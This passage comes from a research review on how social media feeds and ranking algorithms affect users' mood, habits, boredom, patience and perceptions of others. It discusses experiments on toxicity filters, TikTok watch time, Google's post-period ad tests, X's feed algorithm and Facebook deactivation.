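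The questionnaires also differ, which can explain part of the gap because pleasant and unpleasant feelings can change separately. It can't explain all of it, because the questions overlap. The well-being questions cover feeling calm and waking up rested, and the symptom questions cover trouble relaxing and sleeping. If the ranker had increased anxiety as much as the filter did, we would expect at least some decline in well-being.

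The samples look politically similar, with Democratic majorities in both. They may have differed in mental health. At the start of the filter trial, 31% of participants had at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. The filter appeared to do more harm to people who started with worse symptoms, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Timing is a weaker explanation. An early increase in distress might have faded before the Challenge's survey at about four months. But in the filter trial, most of the increase remained after twelve weeks, so it would have had to disappear quickly after that.

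A single trial could test most of these explanations by randomly assigning people to have toxic posts hidden, moved down or left alone, and giving everyone both questionnaires at the same times. A fourth group could have toxic posts hidden only when they came from large accounts. If loneliness is the reason for the harm, that group should do better than the group whose friends' toxic posts are hidden too.

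### Calmer feeds and calmer users

Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts make people feel worse while they scroll. If these small reactions added up, removing the posts for weeks or months should improve people's general mood. The Challenge found no improvement, and the toxicity filter seems to have made people feel worse.

A feed's momentary effects on emotion may not accumulate into lasting changes. A person's irritation may fade within minutes, or the rest of the day may affect their mood much more than the feed does. Hostile posts may also provide something people value, such as news of their friends or the sense that others share their views, so the same post could upset someone when they read it and leave them less lonely over the month.

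None of this shows that toxic posts are good for people in general, because the filter trial measured only the people reading the posts, not those the posts attacked. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still support moderation and suggest two approaches, which they haven't tested. Platforms could put a warning over a toxic post and let users decide whether to read it, or they could treat posts from friends more leniently than posts from public figures.

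The results also don't show that ordinary feeds leave people's usual mood unchanged. Both trials started with people who already used social media, and both changed only part of what they saw. Years of angry posts could have affected their mood in ways that a few months of milder ones would not reverse. The toxicity filter removed almost all hostile posts, but for an audit, the safest conclusion is that the number of such posts in a feed is a poor substitute for measuring how its users feel.

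## Evidence on habit, boredom, patience and views of other people

A person's mood can stay the same while their expectations change. They may come to want entertainment in every spare minute, or assume that most strangers are angry. Such expectations are hard to ask about directly, but researchers can measure how often people reach for a feed, how quickly other activities bore them, how willing they are to wait for a reward, and how hostile they think other people are.

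### How use now raises use later

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested whether using social media now makes people use more of it later. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen quarter of the participants about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use.

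While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a drop of 39%. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that.

Allcott and colleagues explain this with a "habit stock", a running total of past use that fades with time. In a simplified form, with each period lasting three weeks, their model is:

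next habit stock = ρ × (current habit stock + current use)

use = λ × habit stock + everything else that affects use

The researchers estimate ρ at 0.299 and λ at 1.15. Each extra minute of daily use in one period therefore adds 0.299 to the next period's habit stock, which raises use in that period by 1.15 × 0.299, or 0.34 minutes a day. A cut of 56 minutes a day leads to a cut of 19 in the next period, and the remaining effects of both cuts lower use by 12 minutes a day in the period after that. These figures match the experiment's results, but the researchers chose ρ and λ to reproduce those results, so the match does not test the model.

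The model also implies that habit roughly doubles the effect of anything that changes use permanently. A new feature that would add 10 minutes a day without habit would eventually add about 20 with it. By this estimate, habit accounts for 75 of the 153 minutes a day that participants spent on the apps.

Allcott and colleagues also gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits, which cut use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Under the model, the cut should have grown as the habit stock ran down, but it shrank slightly. Perhaps people lost the motivation to keep to their limits, or perhaps habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

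People also differ a lot in how much of their use comes from self-control problems. Allcott and colleagues attribute an average of 48 minutes of daily use to self-control problems made worse by habit. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put the figure below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 60 minutes for 32%.

"Habit" in this model means any effect of past use on later use, not only actions triggered by a cue. After three weeks away from Instagram, someone may lose the reflex of opening it, but they may also lose touch with friends there or discover that they like podcasts. The feed may change too, as it did after the sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied.

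The payment experiment did not vary how any feed ranked posts, and it included web browsers, so it can't show how much personalisation contributes to habit. It also took place early in the pandemic, when people had fewer alternatives to their phones.

### Rising watch time on TikTok

In 2025 the *Washington Post* examined six months of TikTok records from about 1,100 volunteers. YPulse's *Once TikTok's algorithm learns users' vibe* (2025) reports that their average daily watch time roughly doubled. iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025) reports only that watch time doubled for many of them. It adds that TikTok's records leave out how long people watched each video, so the watch times must be estimates.

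The *Post*'s analysis of more than 800 American users, *How TikTok keeps its users scrolling for hours a day* (Gilbert, Sima and colleagues, 2025), found that light users' time on the app grew. They went from 32 minutes a day to 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours (Gallagher, *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, 2025).

The doubling therefore applies to light users. If half the participants had been light users and half heavy, the average would have risen by only 14%, from 136 minutes to about 156.

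Some of the rise among light users may be due to how the *Post* grouped people. Pasricha (2025) explains in *Analyzing TikTok Usage* that the *Post*'s chart orders people by their use at the start. Anyone who was sitting exams or visiting family at that point would look like a light user and then appear to increase their use when they returned to normal. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain much of the 13-minute jump in the first week, but it is a less natural explanation for the 17 minutes that light users added between the first month and the fifth. It should also have made heavy users' time fall, since some of them would have started in an unusually heavy week. Their time stayed level, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain all of the rise among light users unless something else was pushing heavy users' time up.

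Relying on volunteers could also exaggerate the growth in use. People who tried TikTok and gave it up were probably less interested in sharing their records with a newspaper, so the sample may leave out many of them.

Growing adoption is harder to rule out, because some light users may have joined TikTok recently and still have been finding accounts they liked or moving over from other apps. *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* (Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan, 2026) tracked the phone use of nearly 7,000 Americans before and after they started using TikTok. Among those who became heavy users, total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, or about 32 minutes a day, with the largest increases late at night. They also went to bed later and slept somewhat less. Those who barely used TikTok after joining showed no change.

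Use of other social media and games fell at the same time, so some TikTok viewing replaced time on other apps. A person who moves half an hour a day from Instagram to TikTok could double their TikTok time without spending more time on their phone, and researchers with only TikTok's records could not tell that their total phone time had stayed the same.

Light users probably came to watch more TikTok, since regression to the mean doesn't explain the whole pattern. But the records can't show that personalisation caused the increase, because they include no comparison group with a different feed.

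### Turning personalisation off

European law has made such a comparison easier. To comply with the Digital Services Act, TikTok lets users in the EU turn off personalisation. Tubefilter (2023) reports that they then see generally popular videos.

In the Dutch study *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users used their ordinary feed for a week and then a less personalised one for a week. They answered daily surveys and sent screenshots of their recorded use. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and felt more in control of their use, but enjoyed it less.

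Everyone had the personalised week first and there was no separate control group, so some people might have cut back after a week of sending in screenshots of their screen time, regardless of which feed they had. The drop in enjoyment is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that personalisation does provide something users like. The popular videos may also have seemed dull mainly in comparison with the old feed. In that case enjoyment should have recovered as people got used to the new feed, but a week is too short to tell. At the adaptation speed in the worked example, only about 30% of the gap would have closed in that time.

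In Masciantonio and Gugushvili's two-week controlled trial in the EU, turning off personalisation reduced problematic use of TikTok and made people feel that the algorithm adapted less to their preferences. It had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps.

Because this study had a control group, it is better evidence that personalisation affects people's control over their use than the Dutch study is. But as in the Douyin experiments, participants knew what they had changed, which may have affected their answers. The mental health result rules out large effects but not small ones, because a simple comparison of two equal groups totalling 612 people could reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 SD or more.

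Both trials compared people while their feeds were different, so neither shows a baseline shift. The first Douyin experiment hints at one, since *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports lower use after the four weeks without personalisation ended.

### Boredom and switching

People can enjoy a worse feed less without becoming bored with everything else. Surveys suggest that young people became more bored between 2008 and 2020, but the rise began years before TikTok existed. *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) cites these surveys and reports seven experiments with 1,223 people that tested whether the way people watch videos could contribute.

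Boredom made people switch videos more often. When 140 adults had ten minutes with a set of dull videos, they skipped to the next one 9.6 times on average, compared with 6.3 times for a set of interesting ones. Most students also expected switching to help with boredom, and 81% preferred an arrangement that allowed it to one that didn't.

In the remaining experiments, each person completed two short sessions in random order and could switch in only one of them. In one experiment, students watched a single ten-minute video in one session and as much as they liked of seven five-minute videos in the other. The table shows average boredom on a scale from 1 to 7.

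| Test | People | No switching | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' predictions | 231 | 4.59 | 3.56 |
| Switching between videos | 159 students | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Skipping within a video | 166 students | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| Videos of their own choice on YouTube | 174 students | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Switching between articles | 178 adults | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| Switching between videos, broader sample | 175 adults | 2.38 | 2.40 |

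Switching made students more bored, by 0.16 to 0.25 SD, although they had expected it to make them less bored. The effect was weakest on YouTube, where students chose what to watch, and it disappeared there in one of Tam and Inzlicht's two analyses. In the two samples of adults from the general population, switching made no overall difference to boredom.

The order of the sessions mattered in those samples. People who read the single article first rated their boredom at 2.13, while those who read it after switching between articles rated it at 3.07. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows digital switching to avoid boredom often backfires* reports the same pattern for videos in the last experiment, along with the explanation that switching had raised the level of stimulation people wanted. If so, this would be a small version of the shift that reference-point theory predicts.

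Tam and Inzlicht also consider the simpler explanation that people's mood tends to sink during any series of undemanding tasks. In the article experiment, participants found their second session about 0.4 points more boring than their first, whether or not it involved switching. Fatigue would also produce this increase. To separate the effect of switching from that of fatigue, researchers could have one group switch between articles and another read a single long article, then give both the same new article and compare their boredom.

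Even if the contrast is real, it arose within minutes, and none of the experiments tested whether it lasted until the next day. Most of the videos were documentaries several minutes long, and no algorithm chose them for each viewer. The experiments are good evidence that students misjudge what switching does for them, but they provide little evidence about whether a year of scrolling makes ordinary activities, such as dinner with a friend, more boring.

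### Waiting for a reward

Economists measure patience, which they call time preference, by how much larger a later reward must be before a person will wait for it. Someone who takes 100 yuan today over 120 yuan next month is less patient than someone who waits for the 120.

In *The impact of algorithmic recommendation on patience*, Li suggests that a personalised feed might make people less patient because it removes the wait while they look for something to watch. Li also suggests that the feed may put them in a better mood, which might make them more patient.

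Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, tested whether recommendations affect patience among students at Chinese universities. In the laboratory, they randomly assigned about 300 people to turn off recommendations in their short-video apps or leave them on. Everyone then watched for the same amount of time and answered questions about rewards now and later. In a four-week field experiment with about 200 people, a third turned recommendations off in daily life, and the researchers measured patience before, during and after the experiment. They used tasks in which a person divides money between an earlier and a later date, with money left for later earning more.

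Turning recommendations off increased patience only in men. Gong and colleagues attribute this difference to men's preference for more stimulating content.

The laboratory experiment is unusually informative about personalisation because both groups watched for the same amount of time. What people watched, or how the app presented it, seems to have affected their answers immediately. In the field, people without recommendations may also have watched less, so viewing time could explain part of the result.

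There are good reasons to wait for a replication. Gong and colleagues registered the experiments in May 2025, two years after they finished collecting data, and the registry entry gives no effect sizes. The field experiment split 200 people one to two, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 SD or more, and about 0.6 SD among men if they made up half the sample. A clear effect in men but not in women also doesn't prove that the sexes differ, unless the gap between the two effects is larger than chance would produce.

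Patience also varies within the same person. Wiegand, in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, found that people's answers to questions about patience change systematically over fairly short periods. This would not bias a randomised comparison, but a single test after four weeks could pick up a passing state rather than a new usual level. Choosing between sums of money, as people do in these tests, may also have little to do with sitting through a slow first chapter.

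### How hostile other people seem

A feed can also change what people expect of strangers, because the people whose posts it shows are not a fair sample. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) compared people's guesses about Reddit users with data on what those users posted. Over 18 months, 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment, meaning one that nine in ten people would be expected to call hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. Across three studies, 1,090 Americans guessed on average that 41% had done so.

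The same 3.1% of accounts wrote a third of everything on Reddit, toxic or not. Participants in the first study guessed that toxic accounts wrote 38% of it, so they seem to have had a fair idea of how much these accounts post but to have greatly overestimated how many people were behind them. Someone who reads 30 comments, ten of them from such accounts, may picture ten angry people when only two people wrote them.

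The size of the overestimate depends on how "severely toxic" is defined. If a comment counts as severely toxic when only half of people would call it that, 33% of accounts had posted one, and the average guess is about 8 points too high instead of 38. Participants understood the strict definition, since they could pick out most of the comments that met it, but they may have had a looser one in mind when they guessed how many people post such comments.

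It is less clear that feeds cause the error. In the first study, people who spent more time on Reddit or on social media in general were no less accurate than others. People also tend to overestimate the size of small groups of all kinds, and news reports about online abuse could give the same impression to someone who never opens Reddit.

Lee and colleagues also randomly assigned some people to learn the true figures and others to read about Reddit's history. Those who learned the figures felt more positive and saw less moral decline among Americans, so the misjudgement has some effect on how people feel about their country. This single correction did not change their general trust in human nature or their cynicism.

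Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, come closer to testing the effect of a feed. They asked people who had posted about politics on Twitter (within the previous 15 minutes, according to PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*) how outraged they were. Other people then read the tweets and judged the posters to be angrier than they had said they were. The error was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. This doesn't contradict Lee's result, which concerned total time and the number of people who post abuse.

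Brady and colleagues then randomly assigned people to simulated newsfeeds. Some feeds were full of tweets whose authors seemed angrier than they were. These feeds led readers to think the whole network was more outraged, hostile language was more acceptable there, and its members held more extreme views. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found duplicated observations in the data from the first three studies, but reproduced all the reported effects after correcting for the duplicates.

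These experiments are good evidence that the selection of posts can change what people believe about others, at least during one sitting with an invented network. A ranking system that favours posts likely to get replies could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The experiments didn't test whether the belief lasts through a week of ordinary conversations with neighbours.

Over months, real events also change how hostile people seem. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that events outside Twitter drove every major shift in hostility on the platform during the 2020 American election year. A user who thought people had become angrier that year may have been right, at least about the people posting. Stray and colleagues allowed for such events by comparing different feeds during the same months, but their hostility index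 measured how people felt about the other side. To detect a change in expectations, they would also have had to ask people to estimate how many on the other side were hostile, and compare those estimates with an actual count.

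## Whether changes persist after the feed changes

Most of the trials on attention, mood and expectations tested people while their feeds still differed. If the group with a calmer feed is in a better mood at the end of such a trial, that may come from months with the feed or just from that morning's scrolling. If it comes from that morning's scrolling, the difference between groups should disappear soon after everyone gets the same feed.

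Testing people during exposure can also miss a shift. Someone who has adapted to a lively feed feels about normal while using it, so their mood would be almost the same as that of someone who never had it. But they would now feel bad if they went back to a quieter feed. To find the shift, researchers have to change the feed back and keep measuring.

### Google's post-period test

Google's engineers faced this problem when they studied ads on its search pages. They suspected that people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, which they called ads blindness, and that people who see fewer, better ads learn to look at them. They couldn't test this just by counting clicks during an experiment, because the extra ads on a fuller page tend to be worse, so people will click on a smaller share of them even if their attitude to ads hasn't changed.

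Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated the two effects in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They randomly divided cookies, the small files that identify a browser, into two groups. Both groups first saw the same pages, to check that they behaved alike. One group then saw a different number of ads, usually for about three months. In the post-period, both groups saw the same pages again, so any remaining gap in clicking had to come from what people had seen before.

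Suppose that both groups click on 10% of ads at the start. During the treatment, the group with more ads clicks on 8.5% of them. In the post-period it clicks on 9.8%, while the other group still clicks on 10%. Most of the drop came from the ads themselves, and only the last 0.2 percentage points are learned. (These figures are invented.)

The team had tried to isolate the learned effect with statistical models instead, but found this practically impossible. The immediate effect of showing more ads was much larger than the learned effect, and it changed with the season and with other updates to the system.

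A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, and people start to unlearn what they have learned while the engineers are measuring it. The team therefore added a second comparison. Each day, it showed the altered page to a new random batch of cookies from a large pool, for that day only. These people saw the same kind of page as the long-term group, but had seen almost only the ordinary page before. The difference between the two groups on any day showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

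Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, reproduce the resulting curves, which follow ten different ad settings for six months. Clicking changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly according to this formula:

learned change after t days = final change × (1 − 0.5^(t/h))

Here h is the half-life, the time it takes to get halfway to the final change. The final change differed between the ten settings, but one learning rate, and so one value of h, fitted them all reasonably well. The engineers' rule of thumb was that if there was no effect after two months, running the experiment longer was unlikely to reveal one.

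*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the learned changes depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on. This makes it less likely that the gap was an artefact of people deleting their cookies. Many people do, so the browsers that remain after three months are an unusual group, but it is hard to see why that would make the gap vary with ad quality. Google trusted the results enough to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

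The Google experiments are good evidence that months of exposure can change what people expect from a page, and that researchers can measure the change after the exposure ends. But they concern a narrow expectation, whether an ad is worth a click. The results are also only averages, so a few people may have changed a lot and most not at all.

YouTube used a similar design to test more varied recommendations on its home page. One group never got the varied page, while another normally got it but went without for a day. On that day, the second group was more likely than the first to watch something from the home page. This is harder to interpret than a result about ads, because YouTube's system had also seen how the second group responded to a wider range of videos, and may have been choosing better videos for them even without the added variety.

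### A post-period for mood and attention

Extending the earlier worked example of adaptation shows how a post-period could reveal a shift in mood. Two groups start with a baseline of 5. For twelve weeks, one group gets a lively feed at level 7 while the other's feed stays at level 5. Both groups then get a feed at level 5. The table shows the difference in how the two groups feel, first if people react to the lively feed but never adapt to it, and then if their baseline moves 5% of the way toward the feed's level each day.

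| Time | Gap without adaptation | Gap with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the trial | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| End of week 12, feeds still different | +2.00 | +0.03 |
| First day with the same feed | 0.00 | −1.97 |
| Two weeks later | 0.00 | −0.96 |
| Four weeks later | 0.00 | −0.47 |

A survey in week 12 would suggest a large benefit if nothing lasts, and no effect if people's reference point has moved by almost 2 points. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only from the measurements taken after the switch.

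To measure attention, researchers could record how long both groups read equally slow chapters before stopping. Suppose both groups read for 20 minutes before the trial, and at the end the group with short videos reads for 16 while the other still reads for 20. If the short-video group returns to 20 minutes within two days of both groups getting the same feed, its readers were probably tired or distracted. If it still reads for only 17 minutes after four weeks, its baseline has shifted for at least that long.

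Switching feeds can itself bias the comparison, because people who lose a lively feed may be annoyed, while the other group has lost nothing. Moving both groups to a feed neither has used would make the comparison fairer, and repeated measurements would show whether the difference between them lasts longer than a few days of annoyance.

Real effects are also likely to be far smaller than those in the table. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, by platform staff and researchers, reports that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. Any effect that remains after the feeds become the same may be even smaller.

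### How long users take to adjust

A short trial may end before much of a shift has occurred. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the best recent source on timing, reports on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily visitors takes about a month to reach half its full size. If the effect follows the same kind of curve as the one found for Google's ads, about 15% of it appears in the first week, 68% in seven weeks, 88% in three months and 98% in six months.

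Most experiments that platforms run last two weeks or less, which seems to be enough for many purposes. In 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months 95% of the time. A change rarely raises a measure at first and lowers it later, or the reverse.

However, Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the main exceptions, and these are close to what people worry about in feeds. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the opposite for a random group of users, removing some of the quality terms from its ranking formula, including one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, viewing about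 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

Some effects take much longer than three months to develop. When the music service Pandora varied the number of ads, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

Stray and colleagues write that users respond to platform changes over about three months, and therefore suspect that their trial, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, measured effects that had already levelled off. A half-life of one month would fit this fairly well, since seven-eighths of the effect would have appeared after three months.

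The paper by Mladenov and colleagues on training recommenders to pursue long-term goals can't support such an exact figure. They write only that users change over "a period of months", based on the Google and YouTube experiments. Their own results come from simulations. In the main one, a recommender chooses between "chocolate", which is more engaging at once but lowers satisfaction over time, and "kale", which is less engaging but raises it. Each recommendation's effect on satisfaction halves after about seven more recommendations. The researchers chose that rate for illustration, and it doesn't correspond to any number of days.

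All these adjustment times are based on visits, viewing and clicks. Nobody has established a half-life for attention or mood, which could change faster or slower than those behaviors. A gap between groups that grows for three months while their feeds differ might still close in a week once the feeds are the same, so measuring how long people take to adjust can't replace measuring them after the difference in feeds ends.

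### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people start or stop using a ranked feed. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic For You feed and 24% the chronological Following feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these participants, 4,965 completed the final survey.

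The study contains two experiments. The first covers the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and compares those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. The second covers the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed and compares those who switched it off with those who left it on. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. For the political attitudes, positive numbers mean a more conservative position.

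| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Objection to the investigations of Donald Trump | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes together | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Party loyalty and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | 0.03 | 0.01 |

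Switching the algorithm on significantly increased engagement and shifted all the policy and news attitudes. For example, 25.2% of those who switched it on considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off had no significant effect on anything in the table. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the overall measure of political attitudes would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. Instead, it rose by 0.02 SD, with a margin of error of about ±0.04, so a full reversal within seven weeks is very unlikely.

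Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being, which the survey measured by asking how satisfied people were with their lives. The 95% confidence interval for switching the algorithm on is about −0.04 to 0.10 SD, so a small decline in well-being remains possible. Life satisfaction is also a broad judgement that could stay the same while someone's daily mood changed. The experiment did not test attention.

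According to Nature Asia's summary, the political effects persisted after users returned to a chronological feed. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because no participant switched the algorithm on for seven weeks, switched it off and then answered another survey. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from people who had chosen or accepted the algorithmic feed before the study and whose opinions did not change after they switched to the chronological feed.

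These people might differ from those who preferred the chronological feed, who were slightly older, more educated and more frequent users of X. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

A more specific explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people follow. It showed people more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did (27.3% against 21.5%) and fewer by news outlets (11.3% against 26.7%), and some people then followed the activists. Among people who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change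 whom people followed.

The researchers also used a browser extension to record the chronological feeds of a smaller group, including people who had switched to the algorithmic feed. These people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. If they had switched back, they would have seen different posts from before, even though the feed still ordered them the same way.

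This helps explain why switching off the algorithm had so little effect. It did not significantly change the share of conservative posts in people's feeds, probably because they still followed the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Their opinions may have stayed the same because they were still reading much the same arguments, and not because seven weeks was too short to change their minds. The evidence is only suggestive, since the recorded feeds came from just 599 people and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to follow particular accounts.

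### The person, the followed accounts and the user model

An effect can outlast a change of feed because the person has changed, because they follow different accounts, or because the recommender has updated its model of what they like. On X, changes in which accounts people followed seem to have contributed to the lasting effect. In the sleep-reminder experiment, viewing stayed higher for weeks, probably because the recommender had updated its model of users. Google's search pages have no list of followed accounts, so measurements taken after its experiment ended could come closer to isolating changes in the person.

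Researchers could tell the three apart by varying the feed people see after the trial. Once a trial comparing calm and ordinary feeds ends, they could randomly divide each group again, giving some people their usual personalised feed, giving others a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, and showing everyone else the same set of posts. The next table uses invented numbers to show how mood might differ a few weeks later between people who had the calm feed and people who had the ordinary one.

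| Feed in the post-period | What can still differ between the groups | Gap in mood |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Person, followed accounts, user model | 0.12 SD |
| Chronological | Person, followed accounts | 0.09 SD |
| Identical posts for everyone | Person | 0.03 SD |

If the effects are additive, 0.03 SD of the gap comes from the user model, 0.06 SD from the accounts people follow and 0.03 SD from a change in the people themselves. Only the last of these would be a baseline shift. If the gap vanished when everyone saw identical posts, people's surroundings on the platform would have changed but their usual mood would not.

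Detecting a gap of 0.03 SD with this method would take about 17,000 people in each group, which few researchers could manage without a platform's help. People might also open an app less often if it showed everyone the same posts, and it would be hard to tell whether someone felt worse for that reason or because their baseline had moved.

For X, a smaller addition could test whether a change in opinion lasts only because people keep seeing accounts they followed during the study. Researchers could switch the algorithm on for a random group, then return the whole group to the chronological feed and show half of them only posts from accounts they followed before the study. If opinions moved back only in that half, the new accounts had been sustaining the change. If opinions stayed changed in both halves for months, the people themselves had probably changed.

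The causes can also produce one another. A person whose tastes have changed will follow new accounts and watch different videos, and the recommender will learn from both. Even if researchers restored the person's old list of accounts and reset the model, they would gradually rebuild the feed they had just before the reset. Someone whose tastes had not changed would have less reason to do so, so the accounts people choose to follow again are also evidence of whether their tastes changed.

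## Separating the algorithm's effect from other influences

Evidence that a year on a platform made people gloomier would not establish that its algorithm was the cause. Friends' posts, advertisements, or sleep lost to late-night scrolling could also be responsible. How well a study can separate these influences depends on its estimand, the exact comparison it estimates.

### Four different comparisons

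Most studies of feeds vary access to a platform, how it ranks posts, whether it personalises them, or how much of one type of content people see.

| What the study varies | Typical comparison | What the difference includes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Account closed or open | Friends' posts, advertisements, ranking and time spent, all at once | Whether another ranking would have a different effect |
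| Ranking | Engagement-ranked or chronological feed | Which posts people see, and any change in time spent | Whether people would be better off without the platform, and whether personal data matter |
| Personalisation | Feed fitted to the user or generally popular items | How well the items match the user, and any change in time spent | Whether ranking by engagement does harm, since popular items also attract engagement |
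| One type of content | Feed with or without toxic posts, for example | That content and whatever takes its place | How much of that content the algorithm adds, and what the rest of the feed does |

Comparing a ranked feed with no platform can give the opposite result from comparing it with a chronological feed, and both results can be correct. Suppose someone's average mood is 6.2 out of 10 without a platform, 6.0 on the platform with a chronological feed and 6.1 with a ranked one. Quitting the ranked feed would raise their mood by 0.1, but switching it to chronological order would lower their mood by 0.1. The benefit of quitting therefore doesn't show that the algorithm lowers their mood, since ranking improves it relative to chronological order.

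Hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression, yet people who leave Facebook altogether tend to feel slightly better. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues explain that the effect of access to a platform combines several influences. Leaving might spare someone unflattering comparisons but also reduce their contact with friends, and avoiding the comparisons could matter more.

AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports a trial on Facebook and Instagram that reduced posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months. The trial found no measurable effect on beliefs or polarisation, even among people who had previously seen the most of this content. This is good evidence about untrustworthy sources, but it doesn't rule out other effects of ranking, which also changes how much people see of their friends, ordinary news and strangers' arguments.

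### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues, describes an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. According to *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), the main sample consisted of people who said they used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would deactivate their accounts for a month for $102. Deactivation improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

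*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew the study was about deactivation, which made it less likely that one group would answer differently to please the researchers. The experiment compares five more weeks off the platform with five weeks of ordinary use.

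| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Effect on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety | 0.060 SD better | 0.041 SD better |
| Time on the deactivated app | 37 minutes a day less | 20 minutes a day less |
| Time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day less | No clear change |

The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect was not statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the many political outcomes they had also tested. The effect was larger, at 0.111 SD, among women aged 18 to 24 on Instagram, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it should be tested separately.

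People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it that way. They used TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter for a few more minutes a day each. These figures come from the roughly one-quarter of participants whose phones recorded usable data. The 2018 study found a larger shift to offline activities, but it relied on participants' own reports. If they misjudged their time, they may also have moved to other apps.

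People in the trial mostly replaced Facebook or Instagram with other apps, so the measured benefit is the difference between those platforms and whatever people did instead. The trial could therefore miss an effect that recommender systems have in common. If every large feed lowered mood by the same amount, a person who swapped Instagram for TikTok would feel no different, and the trial would show no effect.

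Mood in the control groups was 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse just after the election than at the start of the study, so a before-and-after comparison of only the people who left Facebook would probably have missed the improvement from leaving. The final survey asked about the previous four weeks, and the people who left had spent most of that time off Facebook, so the survey can't show that the improvement lasted.

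### Facebook before the feed

Facebook's early expansion provides a different kind of evidence about access. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, then at other colleges in stages, and to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues combined the opening dates at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of student health. They compared changes in students' answers at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they equate to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%.

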